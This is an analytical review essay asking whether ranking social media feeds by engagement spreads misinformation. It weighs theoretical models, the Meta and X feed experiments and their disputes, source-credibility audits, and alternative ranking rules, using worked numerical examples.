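Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts only to the current post. If the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the forward-looking one decides whether to stay. The forward-looking one also decides whether to open the app at all, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones. They assume that the platform wants to make users happy, so the harm comes from misreading users' behaviour and doesn't require a conflict over profit.

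Let q be the chance that, after a given post, the user still wants more, and p the chance that a post triggers the impulse to continue. If the forward-looking self stays for as long as it wants more, these assumptions give an average session of

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

posts. The first term counts posts the user is glad to have seen, and the second counts those seen after they had had enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worthwhile post brings a benefit of 1.5 and that every post costs 1 in time.

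| Feed | Worthwhile posts | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More substantial | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More tempting | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes raise engagement from 11 posts to 14, so they look the same in the platform's data, although one helps the user and the other removes most of the benefit. If temptation rose until the average session included 9 unwanted posts, a visit would do more harm than good, and the forward-looking self would stop opening the app. The model therefore makes the distinctive prediction that engagement can climb steadily until a heavy user suddenly quits.

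The model describes users' welfare and has no variable for truth. Applying it to accuracy requires a further assumption, that false posts appeal more to impulse, which the model neither makes nor implies. Both tempting and dull posts can be accurate or false.

Outrage is one possible link between engagement and inaccuracy. Li and Gao cite a 2024 paper by McLoughlin and colleagues, *Misinformation Exploits Outrage to Spread Online*, to support the view that low-credibility content spreads through emotional sharing with little deliberation. If anger prompts people to share a post before they check it, false posts should spread most when they are also infuriating. This could happen even if readers neither want false content nor believe the post.

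Li and Gao's data only weakly support the outrage account. Posts with the most angry or disgusted language drew only slightly more of their engagement from quick reactions than posts with the least. A link to a low-credibility site made over four times as much difference on the same scale. But the measure covers only the wording of the post and the mix of reactions, so it may miss calmly worded false claims that make readers furious, and posts that attract more reactions of every kind because they anger people.

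### The people who react most

A feed can also become less accurate because the people who like and share posts are not typical readers. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models the truth as a point on a line. Users' opinions and news items both follow a bell curve centred on that point, so most are roughly right and a few are far off. Most users prefer to click on items from their own side of the line, and all users are more likely to click on highly ranked items.

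Some users also like or share what they click on, provided it is close to their own opinion. The model assumes that people with more extreme opinions do this more often. In the simplest version of its formula, the probability is

1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the distance between a user's opinion and the centre, in standard deviations. The formula gives 12% for someone half a standard deviation out, 39% at one, and 86% at two. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, where η is the extra weight that the platform gives to these reactions. The ranking then sorts items by popularity, so items that get ahead attract more clicks and stay ahead.

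Suppose an item near the truth gets 100 clicks and 10 shares, while an item far from it gets 80 clicks and 40 shares. If shares carry no weight (η = 0), the accurate item leads by 100 to 80. If shares count as much as clicks (η = 1), the inaccurate item leads by 120 to 110. Germano and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, raising η increases total engagement, polarisation and misinformation. They measure misinformation as the average distance from the truth of the items people click on. They suggest a tax on likes and shares, which would give a profit-maximising platform a reason to choose a lower η.

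The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the truth lies at the centre of opinion, which makes extreme items inaccurate by definition. That may be reasonable for a quantity such as next year's inflation, where individual errors can cancel out. But on a question where most people share a mistake, the accurate posts would be the extreme ones, and the same mechanism would promote them.

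Germano and colleagues also examined surveys from Italy and the United States around Facebook's 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which gave more weight to certain kinds of engagement. They conclude that the update contributed to ideological extremism and to hostility between political camps. These findings bear on the model's prediction about polarisation, but they don't test its prediction about misinformation because the survey outcomes don't measure how accurate people's feeds were.

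### Publishers who adapt

Publishers in these models can't respond to what gets engagement. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) analyses a repeated game in which a publisher chooses whether each story is true or false and readers choose whether to engage. In the main case, readers gain from true stories and lose from false ones, but they don't check every story closely. A misinformation site benefits only when readers engage with a false story. It can adjust what it publishes based on how much engagement its last story got.

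Such a site does best by mixing true and false stories, posting more false ones when engagement is high and returning to true ones when it drops, to win readers back. Suppose readers engage with 60% of a site's stories in busy weeks and 20% in quiet ones, and never notice which are false. The site posts eight false and two true stories in a busy week, and two false and eight true in a quiet one. Readers then engage with 52% of the false stories and 28% of the true ones. Anyone who looked only at these totals would conclude that readers prefer false stories, although in any given week they were equally likely to engage with either kind.

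Stewart and colleagues found a pattern in real data that fits this. They collected 1,000 recent headlines from 20 misinformation sites and 20 mainstream ones, along with each story's engagement on Facebook, and had 1,000 Americans rate how accurate the headlines seemed. Headlines that seemed more accurate got more engagement on mainstream sites (an average correlation of 0.13) but less on misinformation sites (−0.11). Both correlations are small, and the researchers did not test whether the sites adjusted their output to engagement as they do in the game.

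The model also includes publishers that care only about engagement, not truth. If they try out strategies without assuming what readers prefer, readers end up engaging more with true stories than with false ones. If they start out believing that readers prefer false stories, they respond to high engagement by posting more of them, and the resulting figures seem to confirm the belief. In this model, pursuing engagement favours inaccurate stories when combined with a publisher's agenda or a mistaken belief about what readers prefer, but not by itself.

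*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies creators who compete to be recommended. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as sensational wording. Both raise engagement. Tricks take less effort, but they annoy users, who skip a post if it is more annoying than useful. In one example, creators could improve quality through time-consuming fact-checking, so quality here can include accuracy.

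Users walk away from pure clickbait, so creators who use tricks must also offer enough quality to keep them. Suppose a user's benefit is quality minus tricks, the engagement score is quality plus tricks, and a unit of tricks takes a fifth as much effort as a unit of quality. A creator could reach a score of 10 with 10 units of quality, which would take 10 units of effort. Five units each of quality and tricks would reach the same score with 6 units of effort, but leave the user with no net benefit.

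Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks rise together in equilibrium, and find the same association in data from Twitter. They also show that making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality that users consume. In the example, harder tricks mean that any given score takes more effort to reach, so creators put less into both quality and tricks. Users can end up worse off than if the platform had recommended posts at random.

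These conclusions assume that users can judge a post before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption is a poor one for accuracy, because readers can recognise sensational wording but often can't recognise an invented figure. If they can't detect a falsehood, a creator doesn't need to make up for it, and nothing in the model would then make careful reporting and false claims increase together.

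### Do readers want false posts?

Stewart and colleagues tested most directly whether people prefer less accurate headlines. They asked 511 members of the public and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites how accurate various headlines seemed, and how likely they would be to click on or share them. Both groups strongly preferred headlines they thought were accurate, and the result was similar when professional fact-checkers judged the accuracy. Since these readers said they wanted accurate news, Stewart and colleagues attribute the opposite pattern on misinformation sites to the publishers.

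Kleinberg and colleagues could reasonably object that a survey question gives people time to think. The answers may record what people want on reflection, while engagement on Facebook also records what they do on impulse. Readers who sincerely prefer accurate news but still click on false stories would produce both the survey results and the negative correlation, even if publishers did not act strategically. Data on timing could separate the two explanations, because only the publishing game predicts that misinformation sites post more false stories just after their engagement rises.

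In the model of Germano and colleagues, readers want items that agree with their beliefs. Users with extreme opinions share such items and believe they are accurate, so they could honestly say in a survey that they prefer the truth. The same reader can therefore count as preferring accuracy in one model and as spreading misinformation in another.

Li and Gao take no position on what users want, because their simulation starts from predicted reactions and doesn't model their causes. But their results do conflict with Germano and colleagues' prediction that giving less weight to likes and shares will reduce misinformation. Li and Gao found that removing likes and plain reposts from the score altogether made little difference. The conflict may arise partly because Li and Gao score each post only once. In Germano and colleagues' model, early shares raise an item's rank, which brings it more clicks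 and shares, so the effect of a small change in weight can build up over many users.

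## Do engagement-ranked feeds spread more misinformation in practice?

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, using stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged. False stories reached more people than true ones, and sooner, and users were about 70% more likely to retweet them. False stories also appeared to spread through longer chains of retweets.

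In 2021, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data by comparing true and false chains of the same size. The difference in pattern nearly disappeared, so false stories had longer chains mainly because more people shared them. This suggests that false stories spread much as true ones do, except that each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on. Even a slight increase in that likelihood can make chains much larger. If each sharer brings in 0.8 further sharers on average, the average chain has 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 sharers, and if each brings in 0.9, it has 10.

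Neither paper isolates the effect of ranking. Twitter introduced its feed algorithm only in 2016, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), so for most of the period users saw the newest posts first. Fact-checkers had also picked the stories, so the stories poorly represent posts in general.

False posts can therefore spread further even where no algorithm promotes them. Two separate questions are whether ranking by engagement adds to this spread and whether people who see false posts come to believe them. Researchers disagree most about the effect of ranking.

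### Facebook's feed against a chronological one

The most direct way to measure the effects of ranking is to remove it for a random group of users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to do this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. From 24 September to 23 December, they gave a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first and left the others with the default algorithm.

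People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms but saw more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Guess and colleagues classified posts by source rather than by checking each claim, counting a post as untrustworthy if it came from a user with two or more reports.

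This result conflicts with the models in which ranking by engagement promotes inaccurate posts. The study appeared in *Science*, and in a letter to the journal, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the algorithm had changed. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

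Details of only some of these changes are public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63, drawing on a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee on the January 6th attack. Some reduced a post's distribution in proportion to an automated system's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement, so a post flagged with 60% confidence would lose 60% of its distribution. Others demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, publishers with a low score for "news ecosystem quality", and users who repeatedly posted claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

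Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a different Meta dataset, which covered views of links to over a thousand news sources. The untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in the period from election day, 3 November 2020, to 8 March 2021. They concluded that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, and point out that they had described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers couldn't tell from that caveat that Meta changed the ranking during the study. *Science* published the editorial *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024) alongside the letter. Thorp said the editors wanted a more prominent caveat than the usual published criticism,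 according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

### How much of the 40.9% survives?

A rough calculation suggests that the direction of the result survives but its size may not. Set the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed at 100. The share in the algorithmic feed was then 59.1. Suppose the emergency changes lowered that share by 24% throughout the experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed. Without them, the algorithmic share would have been

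59.1 / 0.76 = 78

which is still 22% lower than in the chronological feed. On these assumptions the changes explain a little under half of the gap.

Meta's changes probably weren't in force throughout the experiment. The first 40 of its 91 days came before election day. If the changes acted only from then on, they would have had to lower the untrustworthy share by nearly three quarters to produce the whole gap. Jackson also reports that Meta withdrew the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and several others in December, then reinstated them after 6 January. This doesn't fit well with a fall that lasted without a break until March, so something else may have contributed to the 24%, or other measures may have stayed in place. Meta has not published the timing of most of the measures.

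The true effect of the changes could also be larger or smaller than estimated for other reasons. Bagchi and colleagues say a surge of false election claims may have hidden part of the fall, which would make the true effect larger than 24%. They also labelled sources with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, so their 24% and the 40.9% don't measure quite the same thing. People with a chronological feed still saw what their friends shared, and most of those friends used the altered algorithm. If the changes made the chronological feed more trustworthy too, the ordinary gap between the two feeds would be wider than calculated, and the changes would explain less of the 40.9%.

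Bagchi and colleagues conclude that feed algorithms can reduce misinformation, which is consistent with the experiment. They don't claim that Facebook's usual algorithm spreads more of it than a chronological feed. The dispute is about how the feed affects misinformation when no emergency has been declared.

Even if Meta had changed nothing, the experiment also could not isolate the effect of the engagement objective. Facebook's algorithm combined predicted engagement with whatever demotions the company applied, and Guess and colleagues compared that combination with no ranking. A lower share of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed could mean that engagement favours reliable posts, or that it favours unreliable ones but the demotions more than offset this.

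Some evidence suggests that reducing harmful content conflicted with Meta's pursuit of growth. Jackson reports that Meta dropped some of its changes to Facebook groups after an internal study found a steep trade-off between reducing harm and group growth. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by Facebook employees that the company withdrew the emergency safeguards in the interest of growth. These accounts describe why managers made their decisions, but they don't measure how the engagement score affects accuracy.

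### Anger and news on Twitter

Milli and colleagues did not need Twitter's help to run the experiment that Lerman cites. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order. Because the same person judged both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results.

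Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the political tweets the algorithm selected and 38% of those in the chronological feed. After reading the tweets the algorithm selected, people also felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

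For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, although the ranking has a large effect on how long people stay. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' view that what people react to can differ from what they want on reflection. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by these answers, anger and hostility fell, mainly because this removed tweets from the other side attacking the reader's own, but hostility towards the reader's opponents did not fall. Stated preference is a different proxy from engagement, but it doesn't measure accuracy either.

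Milli and colleagues' experiment supports one step of the outrage account, that an engagement ranking promotes angry posts. They did not check whether any of the tweets were true, so the other step, that angry posts are less accurate, needs separate evidence.

Gauthier and colleagues ran a larger experiment on X in the summer of 2023, also independently of the company. They paid users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for an average of seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

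Posts in the algorithmic feed had far more engagement than those in the chronological feed, including nearly five times as many likes on average. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often and posts from entertainment accounts 21% more often. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones.

Gauthier and colleagues did not grade posts or sources for accuracy, so the loss of news posts does not show that the feed became less accurate. Some news organisations are unreliable, and activists can post correct information. The result does suggest that X's ranking reduced the share of posts from organisations whose job is to check facts. This could plausibly make the feed less accurate, but testing that would require grading the posts.

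### Counting views of unreliable links

Audits that rate the credibility of sources come closer to measuring accuracy. In January 2023 Twitter began to publish each tweet's view count. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (Corsi, 2023) used these counts to compare tweets that linked to reliable and unreliable sites. Corsi collected about 2.7 million tweets on Covid-19 and climate change over two weeks, of which 87,769 linked to unreliable sites and 187,643 to reliable ones.

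Accounts with more followers get more views, and so do tweets with more engagement. Corsi therefore divided the tweets into four groups by followers and four by engagement, and compared the views of tweets with reliable and unreliable links within each of the 16 combinations. On average, tweets with unreliable links got 19.2% more views when they were about Covid-19 and 95.8% more when they were about climate change. Most of the difference came from the highest-engagement tweets by the most followed accounts.

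Corsi reads this as evidence that Twitter's recommender favoured unreliable content, but his adjustment for engagement allows another explanation. Suppose two tweets from accounts of the same size each draw 100 reactions, but the reliable one gets 5,000 views and the unreliable one 6,000. Readers then reacted to the reliable tweet 2% of the time and to the unreliable one 1.7% of the time. Twitter may have promoted the unreliable tweet more, or that tweet may have needed more views to get the same number of reactions. Either way, an engagement objective doesn't readily explain the extra views, since a ranking that predicted reactions well should have favoured the tweet with the higher reaction rate.

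Matching also leaves large differences within each group, since the top quarter of accounts by followers includes both moderately popular and enormous ones. People also reach tweets outside the feed, through search, profiles and links from elsewhere. The most common unreliable site in the Covid-19 data was Rumble, a video platform with a single credibility rating even though many different people post videos there.

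Unadjusted figures can show the opposite. In Li and Gao's data on election posts, low-credibility posts got far fewer views on average. This need not contradict Corsi, because reliable outlets tend to have many more followers and he compared accounts of similar size. Matching accounts by size is meant to isolate the platform's effect, although raw view counts are closer to what users actually saw.

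### Six platforms compared

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. For the report, a consortium of fact-checkers and researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 by searching for keywords on health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics. They then sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Professional fact-checkers judged whether each sampled post contained a false or misleading claim.

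For three kinds of account, the table shows the share of posts that were misleading and the average number of interactions per post for every 1,000 followers. The share is calculated only from posts that were misleading, credible or impossible to verify. Low-credibility accounts had shared at least two misleading posts or were already known to fact-checkers for such posts. High-credibility accounts were mostly professional news media and scientific institutions, and the remaining accounts often shared opinion.

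| Platform | Misleading posts | Interactions, high-credibility | Interactions, low-credibility | Interactions, other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 12.7 | 27 | 38.2 |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 0.62 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 0.7 | 8 | 3.0 |
| X | 10.6% | 1.26 | 11.9 | 18.1 |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 4.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 9.6 |

The share of misleading content had risen on TikTok and YouTube since the spring of 2025, when Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* put it at about 20% and 8%, respectively. It barely changed on X and Instagram.

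The sample includes only relevant posts on topics prone to misinformation, so these percentages don't mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. About half of the keywords were ambiguous or associated with misleading claims, such as "vaccine side effects" or "climate scam". Fact-checkers discarded one of these keywords if its first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation, which raises the measured share. Weighting by views corrects for the order of search results but not for the choice of keywords.

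The comparison between platforms is more informative, because the consortium used the same kinds of keywords on all of them. All six rank posts by algorithm, yet the share of misleading posts on TikTok is about 25 times that on LinkedIn. Differences in users, topics, formats and moderation must therefore matter a great deal, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of ranking.

### Why engagement per follower doesn't prove amplification

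Science Feedback divides low-credibility accounts' interactions by those of high-credibility accounts and calls the result the "misinformation premium". It reports a premium of about 11 on YouTube, 10 on X, 9 on Facebook, 4 on Instagram and 2 on TikTok, though the averages in the table imply somewhat lower figures for Facebook and Instagram. On LinkedIn the difference was not statistically significant. Science Feedback overstates the evidence when it describes the premium as an indicator of algorithmic amplification.

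Engagement per follower is the product of two quantities:

interactions / followers = (views / followers) × (interactions / views)

The ranking mainly affects how many views a post gets, while how often viewers react depends mostly on the post and its audience. Suppose two accounts each have 100,000 followers and get 20,000 views per post. If 1% of the first account's viewers react and 5% of the second's do, the accounts get 2 and 10 interactions per 1,000 followers, respectively. The premium is 5, even though the platform gave both accounts the same reach.

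Amplification may still partly explain this, since a feed that ranks by engagement will tend to show people more from accounts that draw more reactions. Corsi's result is also weak evidence of amplification, because if unreliable tweets draw fewer reactions per view but more per follower, they must be getting more views per follower. But his data come from a different year, different countries and different accounts, and retweets by enthusiastic followers would also add views.

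Small accounts often get more engagement per follower than large ones, and the low-credibility accounts on X had about 115,000 followers on average, against about a million for the high-credibility ones. Science Feedback compared accounts of similar size, and the premium remained. Bias from how it selected accounts is harder to correct for. One of its two lists is the 50 accounts with the most views on each platform in each language, and an account with few followers makes this list only if its posts did unusually well that month. Fact-checkers drew up the other list before the first measurement. It gave consistent results, but fact-checkers also tend to notice unreliable accounts whose posts go viral.

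On four of the six platforms, the accounts in the last column of the table got more interactions per follower than the low-credibility accounts did. Much of the premium on falsehood there may therefore come from the weak performance of news media and institutions, which fits the demotion of news organisations that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. On Facebook and YouTube, low-credibility accounts got the most interactions per follower.

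Science Feedback reports that the premium on X rose from about 4 to about 10 between the two measurements. But among accounts it tracked continuously, changes in engagement did not differ significantly between the high- and low-credibility groups, so the rise may come partly from a different selection of accounts. Still, among tracked accounts on X, low-credibility ones gained followers faster, at 1.4% a month against 0.4% for high-credibility ones. On TikTok, which had the largest share of misleading content, high-credibility accounts grew faster, at 4.3% a month against 1.6%.

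### A small share of what most people see

Sceptics argue that misinformation is a small part of what most people read. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed behavioural research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and concluded that exposure to false and extreme content is rare and concentrated among people who seek it out, and that public debate overstates the role of algorithms.

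Around the 2016 US election, 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. Untrustworthy sources made up 6.7% of the political links people saw on Twitter during the campaign. When television was also counted, fake news sites made up about 0.1% of the media Americans consumed. Posts by a Russian influence operation reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the election, but made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed.

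One per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80% of the exposure to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election. On average, a user in that group saw about 400 times as many of these links as a user outside it.

Budak and colleagues also warn against inferring exposure from engagement. In Facebook research they cite, fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. What people share publicly differs from what they read, so the same caution applies to retweet counts, the misinformation premium, and, to some extent, the data of Bagchi and colleagues, which covered only links shared at least 100 times.

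Science Feedback's 25% and the figures below 7% differ mostly because the studies count different things. The lower figures are shares of all visits to news sites, or of all political links. Science Feedback looked only at selected topics, and found that health accounted for about 43% of the misleading posts. A list of untrustworthy news sites would miss a TikTok video about curing cancer with essential oils. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that such lists can both overcount and undercount false content.

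The review's argument is weaker where it claims that demand matters more than algorithms. Its evidence for this comes largely from extremist channels on YouTube, where only 0.4% of recommendations led to such channels and many viewers arrived from outside links, but extremist content is not necessarily inaccurate. For untrustworthy content, the review relies on the experiment by Guess and colleagues, which its authors call the most comprehensive study they know of. Two of the review's five authors, Brendan Nyhan and Emily Thorson, also worked on that experiment, and the review appeared three months before Bagchi and colleagues published their objection to the experiment.

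Low exposure may also be partly due to platforms' efforts to limit it. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may have been worse before Facebook and YouTube responded to criticism in the late 2010s. They expect higher exposure outside the United States and Western Europe, where platforms put less effort into moderation and researchers have little data.

### From exposure to belief

People who see more false posts may not believe them. After three months with a chronological feed, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation or in political knowledge, their experiment's closest measure of how accurate people's beliefs were. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises the companion experiments with Meta, in which reducing reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources did not change political attitudes.

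Gauthier and colleagues offer a reason to be careful with such results. Turning the algorithm off for people who had used it before the experiment had no significant effect on their political attitudes, but turning it on for people who had used the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, participants who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

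They attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. With the algorithm on, people started to follow more conservative activists, and they kept following them after turning it off. In the group that switched to the algorithm, the chronological feed came to contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts. A chronological feed therefore doesn't show what someone would have read if there had never been an algorithm. On Facebook, too, some of the untrustworthy content in the chronological feed may have come from accounts and groups that the algorithm had once recommended.

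The explanation is plausible but not settled. Only about a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed beforehand. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but people who choose that setting may differ in ways that surveys don't record. The experiment also measured mainly opinions. Someone can change their view of Zelensky after reading true posts, false posts or posts with no factual claims, so the experiment can't show that misinformation changed anybody's beliefs.

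Averages over all users may also miss the people most at risk. If 1% of users see most of the false posts, a strong effect on them would barely change the average for a random sample. Budak and colleagues, who are sceptical about effects on the general public, want researchers to study these heavy consumers directly.

### What the comparisons can isolate

Experiments that randomly assign feeds to individuals measure the effect of switching one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. They can't measure the effect of switching everyone's feed, which would also change what friends share and lead publishers to stop writing for the algorithm. Milli and colleagues note that if the ranking has already led people to post angrier tweets, those tweets also appear in the chronological feed, so comparing the feeds understates the long-term effect. The same would be true of false posts. Randomising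 whole regions or communities would capture more of these wider effects.

None of the experiments varied the engagement objective on its own. X's algorithmic feed simultaneously adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, personalises the order and favours engaging posts. To test the objective, a platform would have to change only the engagement weights, keep its demotions the same, and have people grade the claims users then see. Li and Gao changed only the formula, but they simulated the users. Audits such as those by Corsi and Science Feedback measure the credibility of sources or the accuracy of posts, but without random assignment they can't separate the effect of ranking from that of demand.

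The results also become outdated quickly. The Twitter evidence dates from 2023, and X has since changed its ranking system. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that knowledge from one-off online experiments decays too fast to be as useful as he once thought, because the platforms keep changing. Guess and colleagues registered their plan in advance, but Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms.

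Outsiders can use browser extensions to run some experiments without a platform's permission. Tucker and Allen describe one in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that re-ranked posts on users' own screens. But measuring how much false content a whole platform shows requires the platform's data. Science Feedback used the EU's Digital Services Act to request a random sample of public posts from all six platforms. Only LinkedIn, which had the smallest share of misleading content, supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to search tools, and X refused, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements.

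## Can accuracy be put back into a feed's ranking?

A platform that wants a more accurate feed can add an accuracy term to the ranking score, or keep the engagement score and demote posts that look unreliable. It can also leave the existing posts alone and insert others from reliable sources, or change the rewards users get for sharing so that different posts enter the feed. Almost all of these methods need some estimate of how accurate a post or its source is, and that estimate becomes another proxy with its own weaknesses.

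### A term in the score

The simplest accuracy term is a weight multiplied by an estimate:

score = engagement + w × accuracy

Suppose a feed ranks posts by their engagement score plus w times their estimated accuracy. A false post has an engagement score of 0.30 and an estimated accuracy of 0.2, while a true post has 0.25 and 0.9. The true post ranks first if w exceeds 0.05 / 0.7, or about 0.07. But if the false post goes viral and its engagement score rises to 3.0, w would have to exceed about 3.9. A small weight therefore changes the order only when engagement scores are close, and has little effect on the posts that most people see.

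A demotion rule can multiply the engagement score instead of adding to it, as some of Meta's emergency changes in 2020 did. If the platform multiplies each score by the post's estimated accuracy, the viral post drops from 3.0 to 0.6, a far larger cut than a small added term would make. It still ranks above the true post, which drops to 0.225. Multiplication also makes classifier errors more harmful, because a true post wrongly rated as inaccurate loses most of its reach.

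Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale (2025), in *Learning to Control Misinformation*, work out a penalised objective in full. In their model, xᵢ is the emotional intensity of user i's state, from 0 (neutral or positive) to 1 (highly emotional), and u is the intensity of the content that the recommender shows. The recommender chooses u to minimise

cost = Σ(xᵢ − u)² + ρnu²

where n is the number of users. The sum stands for lost engagement, on the assumption that people engage with content that matches their own state. The other term penalises emotional content, and ρ sets its weight. The full formula also makes the penalty fade as content ages, but the researchers set the rate of fading to zero in their simulations. Setting the slope of the cost to zero gives

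u = (average of xᵢ) / (1 + ρ)

If the users' average is 0.78, roughly where the larger simulation starts, the recommender shows content at 0.78 when ρ is 0, at 0.39 when ρ is 1 and at 0.22 when ρ is 2.5.

Pagan and colleagues ran this recommender on 100 simulated users and 4,000 real-world statements, half of them false. Setting ρ to about 2.5 reduced the share of false statements it recommended by about 76% compared with using engagement alone. Raising ρ above 3 made the result slightly worse.

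The formula does not measure truth, and the penalty works because a language model rated the false statements as more emotional on average, at 0.54 against 0.38 for the true ones. This leaves it open to causal Goodhart, since a publisher could write the same falsehoods in a calmer tone, though the simulated publishers never adapt. The penalty would also reduce the reach of an angry but correct report of a real scandal. Pagan and colleagues state in their abstract that median engagement improves in networks with radical users, but in their results for a six-user network it stays nearly constant.

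### Five ranking rules and what people came to believe

The previous experiments on live feeds mostly measured what people saw. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) measured whether a ranking rule made people's beliefs more accurate. Their 2026 version, published under the same title, has the same main conclusions.

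The experiment had two waves and about 1,500 American participants, half recruited as liberals and half as conservatives. In the first wave, 500 people voted on 72 short posts, which the researchers had paraphrased from real ones. For each of six topics, six posts argued for a claim and six argued against it. Participants could upvote a post, downvote it or pass. They upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with their existing belief and 24% of those that didn't, and posts that were more toxic drew more votes overall.

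In the second wave, about 1,000 new participants stated their beliefs on the six topics, read three posts on each, and stated their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rules for choosing the posts:

| Rule | Posts shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Most votes in total, up or down |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
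| Bridging | Most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own |

The intelligence-based rule is meant to find "inconvenient facts", posts that one side values and the other ignores. It does not check whether a post is true.

Only three topics had a checkable answer, and all three were forecasts for July 2023 whose outcomes were not yet known. The forecasts were that the S&P 500 share index would close lower at the end of July than it had at the end of January, that it would be the hottest July on record, and that President Biden's approval rating would be above 44%. Only the forecast about the heat came true. The other topics, content moderation, gender-neutral bathrooms and religion, were matters of opinion.

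Participants gave each forecast a number from 0 (definitely will not happen) to 100 (definitely will). The truth value T is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Burton and colleagues computed two errors:

collective error = (T − average belief)²

individual error = average of (T − each person's belief)²

They then subtracted the error before reading from the error after reading. Suppose the event happens, and two people start at 40 and 80. Their average is 60, so the collective error is 1,600, while the individual error is (3,600 + 400) / 2 = 2,000. If both move to 60, the collective error stays at 1,600 but the individual error falls to 1,600. Individual error therefore falls when people come to agree, even if the group is no closer to the truth, so collective error is the cleaner test of accuracy.

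The researchers drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from each condition and compared how much the groups' errors changed. The table gives the chance that a group with the intelligence-based rule did better than a group with another rule, averaged over the three forecasts. A figure of 50% would mean no difference between the two rules.

| Compared with | Collective error | Individual error |
|---|---|---|
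| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Engagement | 17% | 25% |

Of the five ranking rules, personalised engagement, the closest to a commercial feed, did worst on accuracy. Yet its readers gave the posts they saw more upvotes and rated them as more insightful than readers under any other rule did. A platform that chose its rule by user satisfaction would therefore have picked this one.

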